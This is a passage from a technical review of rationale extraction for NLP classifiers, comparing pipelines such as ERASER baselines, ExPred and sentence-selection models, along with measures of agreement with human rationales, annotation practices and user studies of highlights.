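The pipeline's macro-F1 was 0.417. An attention model that read the whole report reached 0.520, and a model given the question without the report reached 0.472. But when Lehman and colleagues gave a network the passages that the doctors had marked, it scored 0.739, so the main difficulty was finding those passages. The selector usually scored evidence higher than other text, but reports average more than 150 sentences, which leaves many chances for an irrelevant one to score higher.

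DeYoung and colleagues tested this pipeline on ERASER, along with BERT-to-BERT, a version that uses a BERT model for each stage. BERT-to-BERT passes the single best sentence to its classifier, except on CoS-E and e-SNLI, where it marks individual tokens. The table compares both pipelines with the 2016 design of Lei and colleagues, which trains its two networks together. In this comparison, that design was trained on human rationales as well as labels. Each cell gives the label score (accuracy for CoS-E, macro-F1 for the rest), then token F1.

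| Dataset | GRU pipeline | BERT-to-BERT | 2016 design with human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.471 / 0.123 | 0.708 / 0.468 | 0.461 / 0.000 |
| BoolQ | 0.411 / 0.127 | 0.544 / 0.134 | 0.381 / 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.750 / 0.139 | 0.860 / 0.145 | 0.914 / 0.285 |
| FEVER | 0.691 / 0.523 | 0.877 / 0.812 | 0.719 / 0.234 |
| MultiRC | 0.614 / 0.140 | 0.633 / 0.412 | 0.655 / 0.456 |
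| CoS-E | – | 0.344 / 0.519 | 0.477 / 0.331 |
| e-SNLI | – | 0.733 / 0.701 | 0.917 / 0.692 |

BERT-to-BERT's lead on Evidence Inference, BoolQ and FEVER is partly due to its encoder. The 2016 design used older word vectors on these datasets because running it with BERT would have taken too much computing power. On the other four datasets, both models used BERT, and the 2016 design always had the better label score. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that this is because it can select any tokens, while BERT-to-BERT has to select a sentence. That cannot explain the result on e-SNLI, where BERT-to-BERT also selects tokens. The two models' rationales match human ones about equally well on that dataset, but the 2016 design's label score is 18 points higher.

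### Training on human rationales, testing on predicted ones

Another possible reason is a mismatch between training and testing. In the ERASER pipelines, the predictor learns from human rationales (teacher forcing), which nearly always contain the evidence. At test time, it receives the selector's picks, which may be incomplete or irrelevant.

Suppose the selector finds the evidence in a share q of the texts, and the predictor is right with probability a when it has the evidence and b when it does not. The pipeline's accuracy is then

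q · a + (1 − q) · b.

Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time when the selected rationale contains the evidence (a = 0.95) and 50% of the time when it doesn't (b = 0.50). If 70% of selections contain the evidence (q = 0.70), overall accuracy is 0.815, but a developer who tested the predictor on human rationales would expect 0.95. Training on human rationales does not improve b, because the predictor is never trained on selections without the evidence.

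On e-SNLI, the human rationales also contain a clue that the selector cannot reliably reproduce. Annotators had to highlight words in both sentences if the label was "contradiction", but only in the second if it was "neutral". Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, trained BERT on full texts and human rationales together, and it then labeled e-SNLI almost perfectly from the human rationales. They think the position of the highlights probably revealed the label. A predictor that had learned to rely on this clue would do worse with a selector that had no access to the label.

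Carton and colleagues also measured how complete a rationale has to be to work better than the full text. On MultiRC, a BERT model trained on full texts was right 68 percent of the time with the full text and 74 percent with only the human rationale. When they deleted random tokens from the rationales, this advantage lasted until about 40 percent of the tokens were missing. Adding as many irrelevant tokens as the rationale already contained did much less harm than deleting tokens, so it seems better for a selector to mark too much than too little. On FEVER and e-SNLI, a rationale had to keep more than 90 percent of its tokens to work better than the full text.

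Human rationales did not always help, even when complete. The model mislabeled 26 percent of the MultiRC examples when it had only the human rationale, but it labeled about a quarter of those correctly when it had the full text. Replacing the words outside the rationale with BERT's mask symbol reduced accuracy more than deleting them did, but the difference almost disappeared once the model had trained on shortened texts.

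### How ExPred works

In *Explain and Predict, and then Predict Again*, Zhang, Rudra and Anand (2021) set out to correct two weaknesses of the earlier pipelines. In those pipelines, the selector learned which words people mark without learning the task itself, and the predictor trained on different rationales from those it later received. Their model, ExPred, first produces a rationale and a label, then predicts the label again from the rationale alone.

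1. **Shared encoder.** BERT reads the text, together with the claim or question if there is one, and returns a vector for each word or piece of a word.

2. **Auxiliary label output.** A small network predicts the label from the vector of the marker at the start of the text. This prediction helps to train the encoder but is not ExPred's final answer.

3. **Rationale output.** A GRU passes over BERT's vectors in order, so the decision about one word can take its neighbours into account. Another small network then gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale. Where BERT has split a word into pieces, ExPred combines them by taking the maximum.

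4. **Training the first stage.** The loss is the usual multi-task sum, L_label + λ · L_rationale. Mistakes on the rarer kind of word count for more.

5. **Masking.** ExPred replaces every unselected word with a full stop.

6. **Second prediction.** A separate BERT model learns to predict the label from the masked text, and its prediction is the final label.

The paper describes the weights in step 4 as inverse to the frequency of each kind of word, as in the tweet classifier. The printed formula instead multiplies each word's loss by the number of words of the same kind. In a 100-word passage with 20 marked words, marked words would get a weight of 20 and the others 80. This would make the imbalance worse, so the formula is probably a misprint.

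Zhang and colleagues chose λ by adding label F1 and token F1 on validation data and looking for the best balance. They settled on 5 for Movie Reviews, 20 for MultiRC and 2 for FEVER. Values between 1 and 50 worked about equally well, but above 50 the predicted labels quickly got worse.

With the mask from the running example, the second BERT model would receive

> . . . . but . . . superb . . enjoyed . . .

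The full stops hide the unselected words but preserve the length of the review and the distances between the selected words, so the pattern of selection is still visible. Since the first stage has also learned to predict the label, that pattern could itself convey the label.

The second BERT model trains on the selector's own rationales, so it adapts to the selector's mistakes. But Zhang and colleagues removed all training texts for which the auxiliary output had predicted the wrong label, so that bad rationales would not harm the second model's training. They kept such texts in the validation and test data. This brings back some of the mismatch, since the second model never trains on the cases that were hardest for the first stage. The selector also trained on the human rationales for the training texts, so its selections are probably more accurate there than on new texts.

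### Does the second prediction help?

The table compares ExPred with alternatives. "First stage only" uses the auxiliary output's label. "No task supervision" trains the first stage on human rationales but not on labels. The last two rows show BERT models trained and tested on human rationales or on full texts. Each cell gives label F1, then token F1.

| Model | Movie Reviews | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
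| ExPred | 0.915 / 0.348 | 0.894 / 0.837 | 0.698 / 0.640 |
| ExPred, first stage only | 0.884 / 0.348 | 0.907 / 0.837 | 0.718 / 0.640 |
| ExPred, no task supervision | 0.814 / 0.142 | 0.795 / 0.801 | 0.725 / 0.609 |
| Human rationales | 0.899 / 1 | 0.921 / 1 | 0.759 / 1 |
| Full text | 0.894 / – | 0.916 / – | 0.708 / – |

ExPred had better label and token scores than BERT-to-BERT (see the ERASER table above) on all three datasets. On MultiRC, it found 70 percent of the tokens that people had marked, compared with 33 percent for BERT-to-BERT. BERT-to-BERT can select only one sentence, although the human rationales there contain at least two. Learning the label also improved the rationales, slightly on FEVER and MultiRC but more on Movie Reviews, where token F1 rose from 0.142 to 0.348.

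Even 0.348 looks low, largely because people annotated the test reviews more exhaustively than the training reviews. ExPred marked an average of 86 words per review, about 11 percent of the text, which is close to the share people marked in the training reviews. The human rationales in the test reviews average 241 words. About 61 percent of the words ExPred marked were in the human rationale, but it found only 28 percent of that rationale. BERT's length limit also prevents it from marking anything near the end of a long review.

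The label scores are less favorable to the design. On FEVER and MultiRC, the first stage alone scored 1.3 and 2.0 points higher than the full pipeline. The second prediction helped only on Movie Reviews, where it added 3.1 points, or about six of the 200 test reviews. ExPred also scored slightly below the full-text model on FEVER and MultiRC, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that pipelines like it consistently match or beat models that read the full text. A developer might accept losing one or two points to know which words the final predictor received.

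The version without task supervision had the best label score of any ExPred variant on MultiRC, 0.725, and beat the full-text model. This conflicts with the paper's argument that a selector needs to learn the task to support good predictions. The filtering of the training data may explain this result. This version has no auxiliary output to filter by, so its second model presumably trained on more examples, including harder ones.

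The results also cast doubt on Zhang and colleagues' explanation for BERT-to-BERT's lower scores, that its predictor trained on human rationales but was tested on the selector's. Their version without task supervision resembles BERT-to-BERT but trains its predictor on the selector's rationales. If the mismatch were the main problem, this version should have done better on every dataset. It did better on MultiRC, but its label F1 was 8 points lower on FEVER, despite nearly equal token F1, and almost 5 points lower on Movie Reviews. The models also differ in other ways, such as whether they select words or sentences, so the comparison doesn't show how much the mismatch matters.

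### Scores for the soft version

ExPred also has a "soft" version, which ranks words by the selector's probabilities instead of making a yes-or-no selection. The next table gives its comprehensiveness (higher is better), followed by its sufficiency (lower is better). The other columns give DeYoung and colleagues' results for three methods applied to a classifier that combines BERT with a recurrent network.

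| Dataset | ExPred, soft version | Attention | Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.385 / 0.163 | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 |
| FEVER | 0.151 / 0.068 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 |
| MultiRC | 0.157 / 0.031 | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 |

Zhang and colleagues compare ExPred only with attention and gradients. On FEVER and MultiRC, ExPred does better on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On Movie Reviews, its comprehensiveness is much higher but its sufficiency is worse, so its top-ranked words matter to the prediction but do not reproduce it well on their own. LIME, which they left out, scores better than ExPred on both measures for FEVER and MultiRC.

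The comparison is only approximate, because the scores depend on the classifier as well as the rationale, and ExPred uses a different classifier. DeYoung and colleagues also averaged their scores over rationales of five lengths, from 1 to 50 percent of the text, whereas the ExPred paper defines the scores for a single rationale.

Zhang and colleagues left human evaluation of ExPred's rationales for future work. They argue that a rationale with a low token F1 is not necessarily hard to interpret, since annotators missed some predictive phrases and marked others that had little value. That is plausible, but only a test with readers could show whether the rationales are useful to them.

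### Choosing a sentence without rationale labels

ExPred needs human rationales for training, which are expensive to collect. The sentence-selection model of Glockner and colleagues can learn from labels alone. It splits a document into sentences and lets one BERT model classify each of them separately, together with the claim or question. The model also classifies the claim without any sentence, in case the document is not needed. For sentence i, BERT produces a score zᵢ,ᵧ for every label y, and the highest of these scores is the sentence's confidence cᵢ. If lᵢ is the ordinary classification loss for sentence i, the total loss for a document is

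wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

L = Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ

where the temperature τ determines how strongly the weights favor the most confident sentence. At test time, the most confident sentence becomes the rationale and its label becomes the final label.

As an example, consider a true claim and a document with two sentences, leaving out the version without a sentence. The first sentence scores 3 for "supports" and 0 for "refutes", and the second scores 0.2 and 0.5. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.92 and 0.08, the individual losses are 0.05 and 0.85, and the total loss is 0.11. If the first sentence's scores were reversed, the model would be confidently wrong and the total loss would be 2.88. The model therefore learns to be confident about sentences that lead to the correct label and unsure about the others. The calculation doesn't need a random mask, so ordinary gradient descent works.

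This design offers a stronger guarantee than ExPred does. In ExPred, deleting an unselected word can change the selection and therefore the label. Here, the sentences do not affect each other's scores, so after an unselected sentence is deleted, the selected one still has the highest confidence and the label stays the same. The disadvantage is that the model cannot use context from other sentences. If the selected sentence begins with "She", the model cannot resolve the pronoun using a name in an earlier sentence.

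The table shows averages over three training runs. The first number is label F1 in percent. The second measures agreement with human rationales, counting sentences rather than tokens. When there are several human rationales, it compares the selection with only the most similar one.

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | Movie Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full text | 90.2 / – | 67.3 / – | 90.1 / – |
| BERT-to-BERT | 87.7 / 88.0 | 63.3 / 41.6 | 86.0 / 71.7 |
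| Sentence selection, labels only | 90.1 / 79.7 | 65.2 / 21.4 | 53.3 / 40.4 |
| Sentence selection, with human rationales | 90.7 / 91.9 | 67.4 / 46.1 | 85.6 / 72.6 |

On FEVER, the model trained only on labels was as accurate as BERT with the full text, and it usually selected a sentence that people had also marked. On Movie Reviews, it did little better than guessing. Reviewers often discuss both good and bad points, so a negative review may contain a sentence like "chow and wahlberg are both good actors". Training on that review makes the model either treat the sentence as negative or become less confident about praise in general. In the validation data, the model correctly classified 93 percent of the negative reviews but only 32 percent of the positive ones. Human rationales largely solved the problem by directing the model to sentences that express the overall verdict.

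Training was unstable on MultiRC. In one of the three runs, the model never selected a sentence that people had marked, yet its label F1 was 60.9, compared with 36.3 for always choosing the more common label. This score is surprising because the model used only one sentence, and every MultiRC question is supposed to require at least two. Glockner and colleagues found that the selected sentences often shared words with the proposed answer. A logistic regression that used only this word overlap reached an F1 of 58.1. The method was useful here because its rationales revealed a weakness in the dataset that label scores alone would not have shown.

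When the label-only model correctly rejected an answer, it had selected a human-marked sentence only 36 percent of the time. Training with human rationales raised this to 80 percent but hardly improved overall accuracy. When Glockner and colleagues removed all the human-marked sentences from the documents, an ordinary BERT model still rejected 82 percent of the false answers. It seems that a model can reject an answer simply because it finds no support for it, so the sentence that people would mark is often unnecessary.

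Results from a version that can select two sentences support the same conclusion. It selected just one in 99 percent of cases when trained on labels alone, but two in about half of cases when trained with human rationales. Glockner and colleagues examined cases where the model trained with human rationales accepted the answer and had added a sentence to the one selected by the labels-only model. The label stayed the same 97 percent of the time with the original sentence alone, but only 51 percent of the time with the added sentence alone. They conclude that training on human rationales may lead a model to select sentences it does not need for the label, which would make the rationales more plausible but less faithful.

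Even when a selected sentence did determine the label, only a few of its words may have mattered. A model can also use the claim to predict the label, since some phrases in FEVER claims are much more common with one label than the other. On a test set where these phrases no longer help, F1 fell to 65.1 for the label-only model and 67.8 for the model with human rationales.

### Training for faithfulness, consistency and confidence

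*Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021) addresses the missing context by having BERT read the whole document at once. The model scores each sentence and combines these scores with its label prediction. On MultiRC, this raised sentence-level agreement with human rationales to 78.3, compared with 51.4 for Glockner and colleagues' best model. But because the label prediction can use the entire document, unselected sentences may now influence it directly.

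To make up for this, Atanasova and colleagues train the model to have three properties that researchers normally measure only afterwards:

- **Faithfulness.** The program samples a selection of sentences from the scores and runs the model once on the selected sentences and once on the rest. The model gets a reward if the first run gives the original label, and a penalty if the second run does. There is also a penalty for selecting more or less than a target share of the text. Training uses REINFORCE.
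- **Data consistency.** The program hides a few random words, and the model is penalized if the sentence scores change.
- **Confidence indication.** A small layer tries to predict the model's confidence in its label from the highest, lowest and average sentence scores and their standard deviation. The loss is the size of its error.

When the training data also included human rationales, these additions produced modest gains. Data consistency was the most reliable, raising agreement with human rationales by 0.2 to 1.1 points and label F1 by 0.4 points on FEVER, 0.7 on MultiRC and 2.6 on Movie Reviews.

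After the faithfulness training, the model kept its label for 97.4 percent of FEVER examples when given only the selected sentences, up from 85.1 percent. But it also kept its label for 83.6 percent when given only the unselected sentences, barely down from 85.1 percent. The selected sentences had become sufficient for the label but were still usually unnecessary. This is partly because some documents repeat the evidence, but more because the label can often be predicted from the claim alone. Given only the claim, the model without the faithfulness training had a label F1 of 75.6 on FEVER. A FEVER label therefore may not depend on the sentence shown with it, even if that sentence is well chosen.

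The three properties could not replace human rationales. Without human rationales, agreement on FEVER dropped from 93.9 to 56.1, and adding all three properties raised it only to 57.3. The properties helped more on Movie Reviews, raising agreement from 50.0 to 63.6, but that was still about 10 points below the model with human rationales.

### Giving the full text back to the classifier

Some recent models extract a separate rationale but let the classifier read the whole text. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that identifies suspected overdoses from scene investigators' notes. Experts listed features that point to an overdose, such as injection equipment. A small medical encoder selects every sentence that supports at least one feature, and an eight-billion-parameter language model then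 predicts whether the death was an overdose. Nobody had marked evidence in the reports, so three larger language models voted on which sentences to train the selector on.

The researchers tested two language models with three kinds of input. The table shows macro-F1.

| Predictor | Full report | Selected sentences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.811 | 0.778 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3 | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.831 |

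Llama-3.1 did worse with the selected sentences alone than with the full report, while Qwen3 did about equally well with either. Both predictors did best with the selected sentences and the report together. The selection seems to direct the model's attention to the important parts, while the report supplies whatever the selector missed. Gupta and colleagues recommend this combination and point out that an expert can correct the selected sentences before the final prediction. But the predictor can also base its answer on sentences the expert never checked, so correcting the rationale may not change the label.

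*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* goes further and never trains the classifier on rationales. According to the paper, classifiers limited to a rationale often label texts less accurately, and their rationales dictate the label instead of explaining it. A single model learns to classify the full text and produces a mask for each possible label. To train the masks, the program fades out the words outside the mask and checks whether the same model still predicts the label, then fades out the words inside it and checks whether the label's probability falls. The program uses the results to adjust the masks, but not to train the model to classify the altered texts. This should avoid the loss of accuracy seen in some pipelines, but words outside the mask can affect the label directly, so the faithfulness of each rationale again has to be tested.

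## Comparing model rationales with human ones

Researchers often judge a model's rationales by how closely they match human ones. The result depends a good deal on how researchers measure the match and whose annotations they use.

### Partial matches and graded scores

Token F1 counts single words, but people often mark phrases. A measure borrowed from computer vision, intersection over union (IOU), divides the number of tokens that both the model and the person marked by the number that at least one of them marked:

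IOU = |M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H|

In the running example, the model and the person share two of the five words that at least one of them marked, so the IOU is 2/5, or 0.40. DeYoung and colleagues count a match only if the IOU is above 0.5. If the whole rationale is treated as one unit, the model's selection counts as a complete miss, even though its token F1 is 0.57.

ERASER compares passages. The person marked two, "superb" and "enjoyed every minute", and the model marked three single words, "superb", "enjoyed" and "but". "Superb" matches exactly, "enjoyed" covers only a third of the longer passage, which is too little to count as a match, and "but" matches nothing. With one match, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2, and the IOU F1 is 0.40.

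Token F1 and IOU F1 can rank models differently. On Movie Reviews, the 2016 design of Lei and colleagues had a higher token F1 when trained without human rationales (0.322) than with them (0.285), but a much lower IOU F1 (0.012 versus 0.124). The model trained only on labels found many of the words that humans had marked, but it matched almost none of the marked passages.

Attention and post-hoc methods give every token a score, so their token F1 depends on the cut-off. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, doesn't require a single cut-off. The experimenter lowers the cut-off step by step, recording precision and recall each time. Suppose a method ranks the words of the running example in the order "superb", "but", "enjoyed", "every", "drags", "minute", followed by the rest. The four human-marked words are ranked 1st, 3rd, 4th and 6th, so precision as each is added is 1/1, 2/3,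 3/4 and 4/6. One common way to calculate the area is to average these four values, which gives 0.77. A ranking with all four words at the top would score 1.

AUPRC should be compared with a random baseline, because even random scores do fairly well when people have marked much of the text. On Movie Reviews, attention had an AUPRC of 0.417, compared with 0.259 for random scores. On CoS-E, attention had a higher AUPRC, 0.606, but this was only slightly better than the 0.594 for random scores.

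The methods also ranked differently on agreement with human rationales than on removal tests. On Movie Reviews, LIME's AUPRC was 0.280, well below attention's, but removing LIME's top-ranked words reduced the model's confidence more than removing attention's.

### How length changes the scores

Token F1 can also be written as

token F1 = 2 |M ∩ H| / (|M| + |H|),

which shows that it depends on how much the model marks. For a film review of average length (774 tokens, with about 241 in the exhaustive human rationale), the table shows what a model would score if it marked only human-marked words for as long as there were any left, and what it would score on average if it marked words at random.

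| Words marked | Token F1, best possible selection | Token F1, random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 241 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 387 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 774 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

A model that highlights the entire review gets about the same token F1 as one that picks 77 words, all of them correct. ExPred picks 86 words on average, so its token F1 could hardly have exceeded 0.53 even with perfect precision.

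*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) compares its method, MaRC, with nine other post-hoc methods on these reviews. MaRC has the highest token F1, 0.473, and the others score between 0.425 and 0.436. Highlighting the whole review would do about as well. MaRC's lead on IOU F1, where it scores 0.163 and the next best method 0.125, is more convincing because a single highlight covering the whole review would match almost none of the human passages.

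Length affects the other scores too. Recall cannot fall as a model adds words to its selection. *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (2022) reports that recall rose with length on beer reviews, and that a model that highlighted 5 to 15 percent of the words generally had a precision above 90 percent. Removal scores also usually improve with length. If the rationale is the whole text, sufficiency is 0, the value for a rationale that fully reproduces the prediction. A fair comparison therefore requires rationales of similar length, or results at several lengths.

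### How far people agree with each other

The human rationales vary as well. DeYoung and colleagues measured how consistently people marked the same texts, using Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of tokens on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each had marked as many tokens as they did, but at random. Suppose a second person marked the same three words as the classifier in the running example. The two people would agree on 12 of the 15 tokens, so pₒ is 0.80. But because most tokens are unmarked in both versions, pₑ is already 0.64, and κ is only 0.44.

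| Dataset | Cohen's κ | Token F1 | Texts | What each person's marks were compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.62 | 0.62 | 199 | Majority of the annotators |
| CoS-E | 0.62 | 0.65 | 100 | Existing rationales |
| Movie Reviews | 0.71 | 0.80 | 96 | Majority of the annotators |
| MultiRC | 0.73 | 0.75 | 99 | Existing rationales |
| e-SNLI | 0.74 | 0.80 | 9,807 | Majority of the annotators |
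| FEVER | 0.85 | 0.87 | 24 | Existing rationales |

DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement between annotators as substantial or better on all six datasets. The figures for BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI are probably somewhat too high, because each person's own marks counted toward the majority they were compared with. On Movie Reviews, individual annotators had a recall of 0.989 but a precision of 0.693, probably because there were only two annotators, so a word was in the majority only if both marked it. If so, nearly a third of what one person marked was missing from the other's rationale.

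The token F1 column gives a rough idea of how well a model could do. ExPred's 0.837 on FEVER is already close to the human figure of 0.87, though the latter comes from only 24 texts. On BoolQ, a model that scored much above 0.62 would agree with the reference more closely than a typical annotator does, which might mean it had learned the habits of a particular group of annotators.

Working conditions may have contributed to the low agreement between annotators on BoolQ. The crowd workers received $1.50 per document and took 21 minutes on average, far longer than the researchers had expected. For Evidence Inference, medical professionals spent about half an hour on each document, but only one person annotated each, so there is no agreement figure.

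### Enough evidence or all of it

Annotators can also differ because some mark only enough evidence to justify the label while others mark all of it. The two teams of medical coders behind MDACE differed in this way. According to Brinner and Zarrieß, the original marks cover 7.2 percent of the words in Movie Reviews, and the exhaustive marks for the test reviews cover 31.4 percent.

Incomplete human marks also lowered a model's score on hotel reviews. Jiang and colleagues found that their model predicted the labels well but had a token F1 of only about 50 percent. In one review, the human rationale for the location rating was "good location". The model also selected words about the hotel's closeness to a named place, which give a good reason for a high rating but count as a mistake because the human rationale left them out.

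The amount of text that people mark can vary within a dataset. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) compares two film reviews from ERASER, one with only very short phrases marked and the other with a rationale several sentences long. A model that consistently marks short phrases will do well on the first review and badly on the second.

Human rationales can leave out something essential. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) describe a FEVER claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The human rationale left out the album's title, so it doesn't show which album the date refers to. In another example, from a collection of Wikipedia comments, an annotator marked one personal attack but missed a second.

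Some labels give annotators little or nothing to highlight. Annotators of the Wikipedia comments highlighted about 35 percent of the text in comments with personal attacks, but less than 5 percent in the others, because no particular words show that a comment contains no attack. If the human rationale is empty, anything the model highlights counts as an error, even if the model used those words to reach the correct label.

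### Annotators and their instructions

The wording of the task changes which words people mark, even when the texts and labels are the same. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) selected 100 film review sentences from SST-2 and 100 questions from CoS-E. For each text, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the correct label and marked the words that mattered for it.

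The first experiment varied the workers' qualifications. Chiang and Lee had warned that they would reject any submission with no marked words. Even so, about 17 percent of the CoS-E submissions were empty when workers needed an approval rate above 80 percent on their earlier work. Raising the threshold to 95 percent reduced this to 1.7 percent, but some workers still marked only the first word or seemed to choose words at random. Even workers with the platform's highest qualification sometimes did this. For the remaining experiments, Chiang and Lee hand-picked reliable workers after a trial.

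They then gave these workers seven versions of the instructions. In some versions, workers had to mark words that "support" the label, and in others, words or parts "critical for predicting" it. In one, they had to mark words whose removal would lower their confidence in the label. Two versions included sample annotations, with either single words or longer phrases marked. The table shows four of the versions for SST-2. The last three columns show the agreement (κ) between post-hoc rationales for a BERT classifier and the marks of the closest of the three annotators.

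| Instruction | Share of words marked | Function words among them | Gradient | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the label | 36% | 21% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 10% | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Parts that support the label, with single-word samples | 36% | 24% | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Parts that support the label, with phrase samples | 45% | 28% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

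People who were shown samples containing phrases marked more than twice as much text as people who were asked to think about removing words. The instructions also change which method looks best, even though the classifier and its rationale scores stay the same. Integrated gradients agrees most closely with people under the removal instruction, but falls well behind plain gradients when the samples contain phrases.

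Annotators on SST-2 agreed most when given the removal instruction, while sample annotations did not increase agreement. Most of these patterns did not hold on CoS-E, so no single wording works best everywhere. Chiang and Lee also reviewed the annotation documentation for the seven ERASER datasets and found that no dataset's creators reported both the annotators' qualifications and detailed instructions. Without this information, it is hard to tell whether a method's advantage comes from the method or from how people marked the text.

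### Legal experts and European Court decisions

Crowd workers can judge a film review, but most would struggle to say which facts show a human rights violation. The study by Namazov and colleagues therefore relied on lawyers. The labels first had to be corrected. In one earlier dataset of European Court decisions, 3,549 training cases were labeled as having no violation, but only 652 were actual findings of no violation. Most of the others were applications the court had rejected without deciding whether there was a violation.

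The researchers built a new dataset and trained a version of BERT for legal text on equal numbers of cases with and without violations. The model had an F1 of 0.77. They then applied two post-hoc methods to the model.

MaRC searches for a mask whose values λᵢ lie between 0 and 1. It fades word i into an uninformative padding token as λᵢ approaches 0. If x is the text, b is a text made only of padding, and S is the log-probability of the label, the method minimizes

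−S(λx + (1 − λ)b) + S((1 − λ)x + λb) + α (average λ)² + R

The first term pushes the selected words to support the label on their own, the second pushes the remaining words to support it as little as possible, and the third favors short rationales. R favors continuous passages. Each word has a weight wᵢ and a range σᵢ, and adds wᵢ · exp(−d²/σᵢ) to the score of a word d positions away. With σᵢ = 2, a direct neighbour receives 61 percent of the weight and a word two positions away receives 14 percent. R encourages large ranges, so neighbouring words tend to enter the rationale together.

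ISR instead chooses among existing methods for each text. It scores the words with attention, LIME, integrated gradients and several other methods, including random scoring, and tries passages of different lengths. It then keeps the passage whose removal changes the classifier's output most. Namazov and colleagues adapted ISR to return several passages per case, each at least five tokens long.

The table compares the two methods with some of the others. The researchers rescaled both confidence scores so that higher is better and a blank text scores zero for sufficiency. The last two columns show the classifier's F1 when it receives only the rationale and when it receives only the rest of the text.

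| Method | Sufficiency (rescaled) | Comprehensiveness (rescaled) | F1, rationale only (higher is better) | F1, rationale removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC clearly has the best confidence scores. But a classifier is right far more often when it receives only the words with high attention than when it receives only the words MaRC selects. When the researchers removed equal shares of the text and retrained the classifier, attention again did best, and ISR beat MaRC. The automatic tests therefore rank the methods differently, even before lawyers' judgments are considered.

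For the expert evaluation, Namazov and colleagues chose ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. One lawyer, Expert A, knew which right had been violated in each case, read the facts and marked the passages that supported this outcome. A second lawyer, Expert B, then judged the selections from MaRC, ISR and Expert A for all ten cases. Expert B saw only the selected passages and decided whether together they supported a violation and whether they were enough to infer one. Four lawyers had developed the guidelines over twelve trial decisions.

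Expert B judged against MaRC in seven of the ten cases and against ISR in nine. One of ISR's selections, from a dispute over a flat in Moscow, consisted of 25 fragments such as "gift . b . annulment" and "agreement . 7 . on", which Expert B called random words. Expert A had usually marked whole paragraphs or long parts of them, which preserved the order of events. This matters in fair-trial cases, where the violation may be the length of the proceedings. The human rationales were far more sufficient than MaRC's, even though they were shorter (3,959 tokens in total, compared with 5,183).

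MaRC did better than ISR on both the expert's verdicts and the confidence scores, but a gap of two cases in ten is weak evidence that the scores track expert opinion. The format of the test also contributed to the poor verdicts. A fragment can contain a word that matters to the classifier and still be unreadable, and Expert B noted that important terms were sometimes just outside the highlight. A better layout would help in those cases, but not with highlighted dates and paragraph numbers, which give a lawyer no reason to expect a violation.

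The study cost thousands of euros, and the lawyers needed about an hour per decision during the training phase, so the researchers asked three language models, Llama-3.1, Mixtral and Gemma-2, to make the same 30 judgments. Without examples, Llama agreed best with Expert B, with a κ of 0.40 for sufficiency and 0.29 for support. Gemma's agreement was slightly worse than chance on both. Adding Expert B's judgments on four similar cases to the prompt helped Gemma but lowered Llama's scores. With only 30 documents, the uncertainty is large, and the 95 percent interval for Llama's 0.40 runs from 0.05 to 0.71. All three models are also weak by the standards of late 2026, so little can be inferred from the experiment about how well a current one would do.

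### Whether highlights help people

A rationale can look convincing without helping people make better decisions. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested this with social media posts. Participants predicted whether most people would consider a post toxic, with advice from a model that was sometimes wrong. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model had no significant effect on participants' accuracy or on how often they agreed with the model. It did make the task less mentally demanding, which a moderation team might value, and it somewhat changed which kinds of errors participants made.

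In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. If highlights have this effect, more plausible highlights could make the problem worse, because people find it harder to reject a wrong label when the reason given for it is persuasive.

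Written explanations may be more useful than highlights in some cases. *BiasX* (2023) reports an experiment with more than 450 participants, in which people recognized subtly toxic posts better when a system spelled out the prejudice that a post implied. A highlight would probably help less with such posts, since the offensive meaning is often not in any particular word. But when the written explanation missed the implied prejudice, it could be unhelpful or even harmful.

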